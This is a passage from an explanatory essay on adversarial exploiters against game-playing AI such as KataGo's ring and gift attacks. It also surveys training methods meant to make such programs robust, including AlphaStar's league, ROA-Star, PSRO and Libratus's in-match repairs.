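| KataGo, June 2022, undefended | 10% | 97% | – |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 13% | 47% | – |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 13% | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 9% | 75% | 56% |
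| KataGo after the arms race | 26% | 59% | 42% |
| Transformer | 467% | – | 78% |

Tseng and colleagues give a higher estimate of KataGo's training compute than Wang and colleagues did, so the first row shows 10% instead of 14%. The percentage in the last row is high because the transformer had little training and the exploiter's total includes its earlier training against KataGo. The extra training against the transformer took less compute than training the transformer itself.

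The 2024 exploiter may have been better than the 2023 one, so the rows for those two years don't show that KataGo got worse.

The defences did make attacks harder. The exploiter that started without rings won 81% of its games against the arms-race version of KataGo at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. But the arms race also left KataGo weaker than the undefended network of 2022, which won 66% of their games with 4,096 visits each.

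Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that doesn't use rings. KataGo gives away two stones, apparently because it predicts that it can then capture one, but the rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network has an input that marks such forbidden moves. This "gift attack" won 91% of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo at 512 visits, but it did worse than the ring attacks when KataGo searched more.

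A human amateur can stop all the ring attacks by capturing the group inside, and the gift attack by not giving the stones away. Pelrine repeated several of the attacks by hand against the defended programs.

### KataGo since 2024

The newest KataGo network with published results against a purpose-built exploiter appears to be from May 2024. The public training run continued after that, and KataGo's news page lists a new version in April 2025 and, a month later, a request that training volunteers update their software. By October 2026, the published results were more than two years old.

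*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) cites an old result for its win rate above 97% against KataGo, which was achieved against the undefended network of 2022. The same work criticises attacks of this kind for requiring a lot of computation. It offers a less demanding method, MADRID, which searches for situations where a policy plays badly and does not train an opponent.

I suspect a newly trained exploiter would still beat the current KataGo at ordinary search depths. New exploiters beat every earlier defence, including the one in the last published test, which followed almost a year and a half of training on rings. I'm less sure about very deep search, where the exploiters' win rates had already fallen. Finding out would take another attempt, using a few thousand processor-days.

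### One blind spot, or a general gap?

One common interpretation of the results is that Go programs happen to have one rare weakness, perhaps because of how their networks are built. Another is that we can infer little about a program's worst case from its average strength, in Go or anywhere else.

The distinction can be made exact. Let w(σ) be the chance that the program beats strategy σ, and μ(σ) the share of ordinary opponents who use σ. Then

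average strength = Σ μ(σ) × w(σ), and worst case = the smallest w(σ).

If one opponent in 100,000 builds rings and the program loses to all of them, its average win rate falls by 0.001 percentage points. That drop is too small to show up in a rating, even though the program's worst-case win rate is zero. A program can therefore do well on average and very badly in the worst case, but people disagree about how often this is true of strong programs.

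This transformer also misjudged rings, which suggests that the error isn't specific to convolutional networks. A reader who had blamed convolutions withdrew the idea in a comment under *Beyond the Board*, a post about the defences. Tseng and colleagues leave open the possibility that a much deeper transformer would do better.

The same reader suggested that the gift attack and some of the later ring attacks exploit a horizon, with the disaster just too far ahead for the network to detect. If so, more search should fix most cases. It did fix eight of ten positions, but the five failures with a billion visits are hard to explain that way.

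If the blind-spot reading is right, enough practice with rings should also solve the problem, and exploiters should then find nothing as good. The first prediction may still hold. In the arms race, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to stop them, so Tseng and colleagues think a much larger collection of attacks might be enough. On the second prediction, the passing trick and the gift attack exploited real weaknesses without using rings, but both became less effective as KataGo searched more. Nearly all the attacks that survive deep search use rings, which suggests that rings are special.

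If programs that are strong on average are generally much weaker in the worst case, strong programs for other games should also lose to exploiters that took much less compute to train. There is some evidence for this, but it is limited. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Timbers and colleagues in which an exploiter won 65% of games against a copy of AlphaZero with 800 visits, but AlphaZero was also playing Go. The Pokémon exploiters that Angliss and colleagues trained won nearly every game, but their opponents, like the wrestlers, were not better than people. These results therefore don't show whether a vastly superhuman program for a different game would fail. Wang and colleagues say that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

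I think the evidence supports a limited version of the general reading. KataGo was very strong on average, but an opponent that could train against a frozen copy for a million games still beat it, and patching it against known attacks didn't protect it from new ones. How far this applies to other games is much less clear.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness, now that their results with a transformer have cast doubt on network design as the explanation. Copies of a program that all judge groups in the same way may never build the rings that would expose the mistake. If the researchers are right, a Go program trained against more varied opponents should be harder to exploit, even with the same network design.

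## Training methods meant to close the gaps

If all copies of a program share a weakness, training needs another source of variety. Changing the conditions of each training game takes the fewest resources, because developers don't have to train a second program.

### Randomising the game

OpenAI's developers varied the lineups, the heroes' starting strength, their items, the lanes they could use and the health of the monster Roshan. Berner and colleagues compare this to robotics, where varied simulations have helped programs cope with real machines. They also hoped the variety would help the program discover skills that require a long series of correct actions.

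Killing Roshan is such a skill. If a version's heroes can take away only a tenth of his full health before they die, they never kill him when he starts at full health, but they succeed about one time in ten when his starting health is chosen uniformly at random between zero and full.

The random items may have helped too. Pajkatt beat OpenAI's one-on-one bot by buying a magic wand early, a purchase the bot had never encountered, whereas Berner and colleagues report that OpenAI Five did well against people who bought many different items. The two programs differed in so many other ways that this is only weak evidence that the randomisation helped.

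The lane assignments, which discouraged the heroes from moving as one group, brought little benefit in the developers' own test. This suggests that the program could become strong without them. But the test measured only the program's rating against a fixed set of reference agents, so the assignments may still have helped against opponents who split up, like the team that won ten games in a row in the Arena.

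Randomisation takes little extra computation, but it only covers what the developers think to vary. It also changes the situations more than the opponents. A copy of the program that starts with extra gold will probably spend it on the same plan. The Arena was the closest OpenAI came to testing the program against a new exploiter, and the program lost repeatedly to one team there despite the randomisation in its training.

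### AlphaStar's league

DeepMind went further with the improved AlphaStar of 2019 by training some agents purely to attack others. Twelve agents learned at the same time in what DeepMind called a league, and the system regularly saved frozen copies of them as further opponents. By the end the league had almost 900 players. Vinyals and colleagues describe three roles:

- **Main agents**, one for each of StarCraft's three factions, try to beat everyone in the league. These are the agents that later played people.
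- **Main exploiters**, also one for each faction, train only against the main agents. When one of them beats all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or runs out of time, the system saves a copy and resets the exploiter to its starting point.
- **League exploiters**, two for each faction, look for strategies that beat the whole league. After saving a copy, the system resets them only a quarter of the time.

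In ordinary self-play, a rush that beats the newest version of an agent but loses to most others soon disappears. A main exploiter is trained only to beat the current main agents, so it can keep using the rush even if it would fail against other opponents. Once the system has saved a copy of the exploiter, the main agents can keep meeting the rush for the rest of training.

The exploiters still have to discover the rush. All the agents started from networks trained on 971,000 recorded games to imitate people. During training, the main agents also received rewards for following build orders (the sequence in which a player produces buildings and units) from human games, and the system penalised all agents for straying too far from human behaviour. Vinyals and colleagues give an example of why this was necessary. A program that has learned to fight with ground units will use flying units badly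 when it first tries them and lose, so it will go back to ground units.

In a simplified version of AlphaStar's training, a program without human data reached a rating of 149, below the 418 of the game's "Very Easy" computer player. A program trained only to imitate people reached 936, and one trained with all the human data reached 1,540. These runs were shorter than AlphaStar's full training, but they suggest that self-play without human data would have missed most of what people do in StarCraft.

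### Picking the harder opponents

With hundreds of frozen players, most games would be wasted on opponents that the main agent already beats. The league therefore draws opponent B with probability

f(w_B) / Σ f(w_C),

where w_B is the agent's chance of beating B and the sum covers every possible opponent C. For main agents the usual choice is

f(w) = (1 − w)^p,

where a larger p concentrates more of the games on the hardest opponents. An opponent that always loses has f = 0 and never appears.

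In a league of 100 frozen players with p = 2, the main agent might beat 99 of them in 95% of games but lose 90% of games to the last, a rusher, because it has stopped scouting. Each of the 99 has f = 0.05² = 0.0025, for a total of 0.2475, and the rusher has f = 0.9² = 0.81. The rusher is therefore chosen as the opponent 0.81/1.0575, or about 77%, of the time, compared with 1% if every player were equally likely to be chosen.

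In the earlier scouting example, scouting helped on balance only if opponents rushed in more than about 3.2% of games. AlphaStar's main agents drew half their opponents from all past players in this way, so the rusher would appear in about 38% of all games. Once the agent scouts again and loses only 30% of its games against the rusher, the rusher's share drops to about 13%, which is still enough for the agent to keep scouting. If all past players were drawn equally often, the rusher would appear in only 0.5% of games, and the agent would never learn to scout again.

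Another 35% of games were against current main agents, and the last 15% were against exploiters and against older main agents that the agent could no longer beat.

Main exploiters have the opposite problem, because a newly reset exploiter loses nearly every game against a current main agent. If its win rate is below 20%, it often plays older versions instead, chosen with weight f(w) = w(1 − w), where w is its win rate against each version. This weighting favors even matches. An opponent the exploiter beats half the time is about 13 times as likely to be chosen as one it beats in 2% of games.

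### What the exploiters added

Vinyals and colleagues tested parts of the league separately, using one map and only the Protoss faction. The first experiment compared ways of choosing opponents in a league without exploiters.

| Opponents in training | Rating | Lowest win rate against any past version |
|---|---|---|
| Current version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | about 70% |
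| Harder past versions more often | 1,273 | about 70% |
| Half current, half harder past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

Pure self-play was rated almost as high as the best method, but it forgot more about how to beat its past versions. On average over training, at least one past version could beat it in more than half of their games.

The next experiment added the exploiters.

| Agents in the league | Rating of the main agent | Score of the whole population |
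|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With league exploiters as well | 1,824 | 62% |

The population score comes from contests between groups of players, where each group uses whichever mixture of its players is hardest to exploit. A low score means a rival group can find a mixture that beats it. The exploiters helped a good deal by both measures.

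However, the ratings may overstate the improvement, because an agent that trains with league exploiters practices against the kind of opponent that makes up about a third of the test. The test opponents were 17 agents with hand-picked strategies and 40 agents from an earlier stage of a full league, including 20 league exploiters.

The 17 agents with hand-picked strategies are a more relevant test. The researchers trained them separately from the league, each to follow an unusual human strategy such as early flying units or a cannon rush, in which the attacker builds cannons next to the enemy's base. AlphaStar's main agents got steadily better against these opponents without ever meeting them in the league. But the main agents had also practised following strategies from human games, so the league may well have contained similar attacks.

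In *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023) examined the published recordings of AlphaStar's anonymous games and found that top-ranked players had still beaten it easily with cannon rushes and other uncommon strategies. A human's cannon rush may be much better than one by an agent that only learned to follow the build order, so practice against the agent may not prepare a program for the human's version.

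The league also required a lot of computation. It trained twelve agents for 44 days, each on 32 of Google's specialised processors, for a total of about 17,000 processor-days. Exploiters used three quarters of this, though none of them played a ranked game against people. According to DeepMind (2019), the process was fully automated, and the league started from the imitation networks without any agents from earlier experiments.

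Vinyals and colleagues report that the main exploiters became less successful during training, and take this as a sign that the main agents had become more robust. They don't report freezing the finished main agent and training a new exploiter against it. Huang and colleagues saw the same decline in exploiter success in their own copy of the league, but thought the exploiters had become worse at searching. An exploiter that explores freely against a strong opponent may find no weakness even when one exists.

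### Exploiters with assignments

Huang and colleagues at Tencent tried to solve this in their program ROA-Star by giving each new exploiter a particular human build order to follow until its next reset. In the first of two kinds of assignment, they chose build orders with which the main agent already won often. The exploiter started as a copy of the main agent and tried to execute the build order better, which could reveal mistakes in how the main agent controlled its units.

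The other kind of exploiter used build orders that the main agent followed badly. If the main agent's copies never build hidden cannons properly, they give each other no practice against that strategy. The exploiter started from the imitation network and earned a reward for each correct building or unit up to its first mistake. Another training signal pushed it towards the item it should have produced at that point. Without this, an exploiter could collect rewards by producing the common units on the list and leaving out the one that made the strategy work.

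The researchers also trained a network on about 121,000 human games to predict the opponent's units, technology and the location of important buildings from what the program has seen. The program uses the network's internal summary as an extra input.

The same predictions provide a reward for scouting. Let H(t) be the prediction error at time t, the sum of −ln p over everything the network has to predict, where p is the probability it gave to the correct answer. Every 30 seconds, the program receives

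max(H(t) − lowest H in the next 30 seconds, 0).

Suppose the network estimates a 10% chance that there are hidden cannons, then a scout finds them and the estimate rises to 95%. The error for that item falls from 2.30 to 0.05, so the program gains 2.25 points. The program isn't penalized when the error rises, because error naturally grows as the game gets more complicated.

This directly addresses the problem of forgotten scouting, because the program is now rewarded for gathering information even when no opponent in the league is rushing. The network can also recognise a human strategy that no league member plays. But the researchers froze it after training on human games, so it may misread a strategy that neither people nor league members use. The program must also learn the right response, which it can practise only against opponents in the league.

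### ROA-Star against professionals

In five-day training runs, Huang and colleagues measured each main agent's worst win rate against any main agent from the other runs. For their copy of AlphaStar, it was 6%. Adding the opponent predictions and the scouting reward raised it to 19%, adding the new exploiters instead raised it to 21%, and adding all of them raised it to 50%. With exploiters whose build orders were chosen at random, it was only 12%, so how the build orders are assigned seems to matter.

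The predictions helped most where AlphaStar was weakest. They raised its win rate from 22% to 52% against an agent that always attacked with teleporting Stalkers, and by 6 to 10 percentage points against three other fixed strategies.

After ten days of training, the researchers tested both agents against every player from both leagues. ROA-Star's worst win rate was 44%, while the AlphaStar copy beat one opponent in only 1% of games. This is a harder test than games within one league, since each agent also met exploiters that it hadn't trained with. Still, the AlphaStar exploiters had trained to beat AlphaStar, so a new exploiter trained against the finished ROA-Star might do much better.

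Three professionals each played the final version of ROA-Star 20 times, which gave them a chance to look for weaknesses, and Huang and colleagues encouraged them to try different methods. ROA-Star won 12 games against Cyan and 10 each against Jieshi and MacSed, or 32 out of 60. It also won 3–2 against herO, who was then ranked second among professional Protoss players.

ROA-Star's win rate fell as the professionals got to know it. It would have won a best-of-five match against each of the three, so it won at least three of its first five games with each player. Its overall result against both Jieshi and MacSed was 50%, so it won at most seven of the remaining 15 games against each of them. Huang and colleagues fairly conclude that nobody found a strategy that could beat the program continuously, but these two players won more than half of their later games.

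Twenty games is more than most professionals have played against such programs, but few compared with the thousand that OpenAI's visitors needed to find three tricks. The result is also limited to one faction and one map. But the games included a cannon rush by a professional, which ROA-Star scouted and successfully defended against.

ROA-Star seems to have needed less computing power than AlphaStar, but not orders of magnitude less, as Huang and colleagues write. According to their table, AlphaStar ran 16,000 games at once and processed 50,000 steps a second for each learning agent, compared with 2,400 games and 11,000 steps for ROA-Star. These figures differ by a factor of about five to seven, and ROA-Star trained for slightly longer.

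### Calculating which opponents to train against

AlphaStar's developers set the proportions of its different opponents themselves. An older method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), calculates them. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) describes this method, which builds up a population of policies.

1. Play every policy in the population against every other, and record the average results in a table.
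2. Treat the table as a small game in which a player's only move is to choose a policy, and calculate an equilibrium mixture for it.
3. Train a new policy against opponents drawn from that mixture.
4. Add the new policy to the population and start again.

In rock, paper, scissors, suppose the population starts with a policy that always plays rock. The only possible mixture is rock every time, so the first round adds paper. Paper beats rock, so the mixture becomes paper every time, and the second round adds scissors. With all three in the population, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time, and no new policy can beat that mixture on average.

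Simple self-play returned to rock at this point. PSRO avoids this by keeping the old policies in the table. But the example is also a worst case, because the mixture remains as exploitable as possible until the population contains every strategy in the game. Lanctot and colleagues cite evidence that an equilibrium in many larger games requires only a small part of the available strategies.

Each round requires a full training run, much of which may go to relearning basic skills. The table also grows exponentially with the number of players, since n players with K policies each produce K^n entries. If all ten heroes in a Dota match counted as separate players with ten policies each, the table would have ten billion entries. The researchers therefore built another version that trains a fixed number of policies in parallel and doesn't store the table, but its calculations are less exact.

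An equilibrium mixture can also leave out most of the population. Lanctot and colleagues warn that a policy trained against such a mixture may not learn what to do in situations that no equilibrium strategy reaches. They therefore give each of the N policies in the population a probability of at least γ/N. In their poker experiments, exploitability was lowest with γ = 0.4. With that value and ten policies, each policy appears in at least 4% of games. If one of the ten rushes, that is just enough to preserve the scouting habit in the earlier example, but no value of γ can add a rush that isn't in the population.

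### Opponents from a separate training run

Lanctot and colleagues first tested their method on laser tag, where two players move around a small map and score points by hitting each other with light beams. They trained several pairs of players by ordinary reinforcement learning, with a different random starting point for each pair. Then they had players from different pairs play each other.

An opponent from another pair is about the mildest kind of unfamiliar opponent, since all the players had learned the same game by the same method. Even so, players scored 34% fewer points against such opponents on the smallest map and 72% fewer on the largest. With the parallel version of PSRO, the drops were only 5.5% and 15%. In two other games, where players hardly had to respond to each other, separate training made almost no difference.

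The researchers also used Leduc poker, a six-card game small enough that they could calculate the best possible opponent exactly. The test therefore covers every strategy, including those that no agent in the population plays. PSRO quickly became less exploitable but then stopped improving. A version of fictitious play with neural networks eventually did better.

PSRO did worse against the best possible opponent, but it won more against several weak opponents with fixed strategies. Lanctot and colleagues think its policies had learned to recognise an opponent's mistakes and adapt during the game.

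### Strategies from a language model

Several papers propose ways to run the PSRO loop with fewer resources. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) aims to remove game simulation from it, and *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) aims to train the new policies with less data. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) proposes another PSRO variant. Using fewer resources per round would allow larger populations, but a larger population can still miss a strategy if no training run discovers it.

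*Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) uses a language model to generate the new policies as computer code that people can read. In principle, this could help with strategies that random exploration almost never finds, such as the earlier example of a rush that takes 15 unusual decisions in a row. A language model that has read players' guides could write down all 15.

A training method that learns from written descriptions would probably work best against cheese strategies that players have already described. Cannon rushes and hidden barracks have been on players' websites for years, but there was apparently no description of the ring attack on KataGo until an exploiter found it.

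The code also has to play the strategy well. Writing a good rule for a small card game is much easier than writing a program that controls a StarCraft army, and AlphaStar's trouble with cannon rushes suggests that a program may learn little from an attacker that plays badly. A convincing test would be to freeze a player trained against these coded opponents, then train a new exploiter against it without access to the language model's ideas.

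### Repairs during a match

Libratus, a poker program from Carnegie Mellon University, was updated while people looked for its weaknesses. It played two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, in which players may bet any amount up to all their chips. In *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, Brown and Sandholm (2018) put the number of decision points at 10^161, far too many to calculate a strategy for each, so their program learned a simplified game with a limited list of bet sizes. If an opponent bets $101, a program of this kind can treat it as $100.

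Opponents can exploit larger gaps in the list of bet sizes. Suppose the pot is $200 and the list contains bets of $100 and $200. An opponent bets $149, which the program rounds down to $100. The program's hand wins 27% of the time. Ignoring later bets, calling a real $100 bet would gain it 0.27 × 300 − 0.73 × 100 = $8 on average. Calling $149 comes to 0.27 × 349 − 0.73 × 149, an average loss of about $15. An opponent who notices this can repeat the bet whenever a similar hand comes up.

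Libratus had two ways to deal with bets that weren't on its list, the first of which worked during the hand. From the third of the four betting rounds, or earlier if little enough of the game remained, the program calculated a new, more detailed strategy for the rest of the hand. If the opponent then made an unexpected bet, it calculated again with that exact bet included, so it didn't need any earlier practice with the bet.

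A new strategy for one part of a hand can create weaknesses elsewhere, because opponents may change how they play to reach that part. Libratus therefore computed new strategies to fit its overall plan. Brown and Sandholm prove that if its estimates of what the opponent can win are off by at most Δ, the result is at most 2Δ more exploitable than the best strategy that changes only those parts of the game. This method covers bets nobody has tried before but doesn't fix mistakes in the early rounds, where Libratus still followed its original plan.

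In the second method, a separate part of the program added missing bets to the plan during the competition and calculated responses to them. There were too many possible bets to add them all, so it used the opponents' actual bets to choose which to add. Players who had found a useful bet size therefore could not count on it working for the rest of the match.

The program didn't try to exploit the professionals' mistakes because, according to Carnegie Mellon University, doing so would have left it open to exploitation if they changed their strategy.

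Four professionals played 120,000 hands against Libratus over 20 days. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros* reports that they finished $1,766,250 in chips behind, or almost $15 a hand. They had far more opportunity to find and repeat a trick than OG or MaNa did. But the result doesn't show how much the repairs contributed, because Libratus also relied on calculations it made during each hand.

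These calculations work because a poker hand is short and its rules are simple enough to simulate exactly. The Pokémon program PokaiTrainer similarly revises its guesses about an opponent's team during a battle. In StarCraft or Dota 2, a program can't calculate the rest of the game whenever an opponent does something strange.

When developers fix weaknesses only after an opponent finds them, the result also depends on how thoroughly the opponent searches. Libratus faced four people, while KataGo's defenders faced an exploiter that could train for a million games and found new attacks after they had fixed the old ones.
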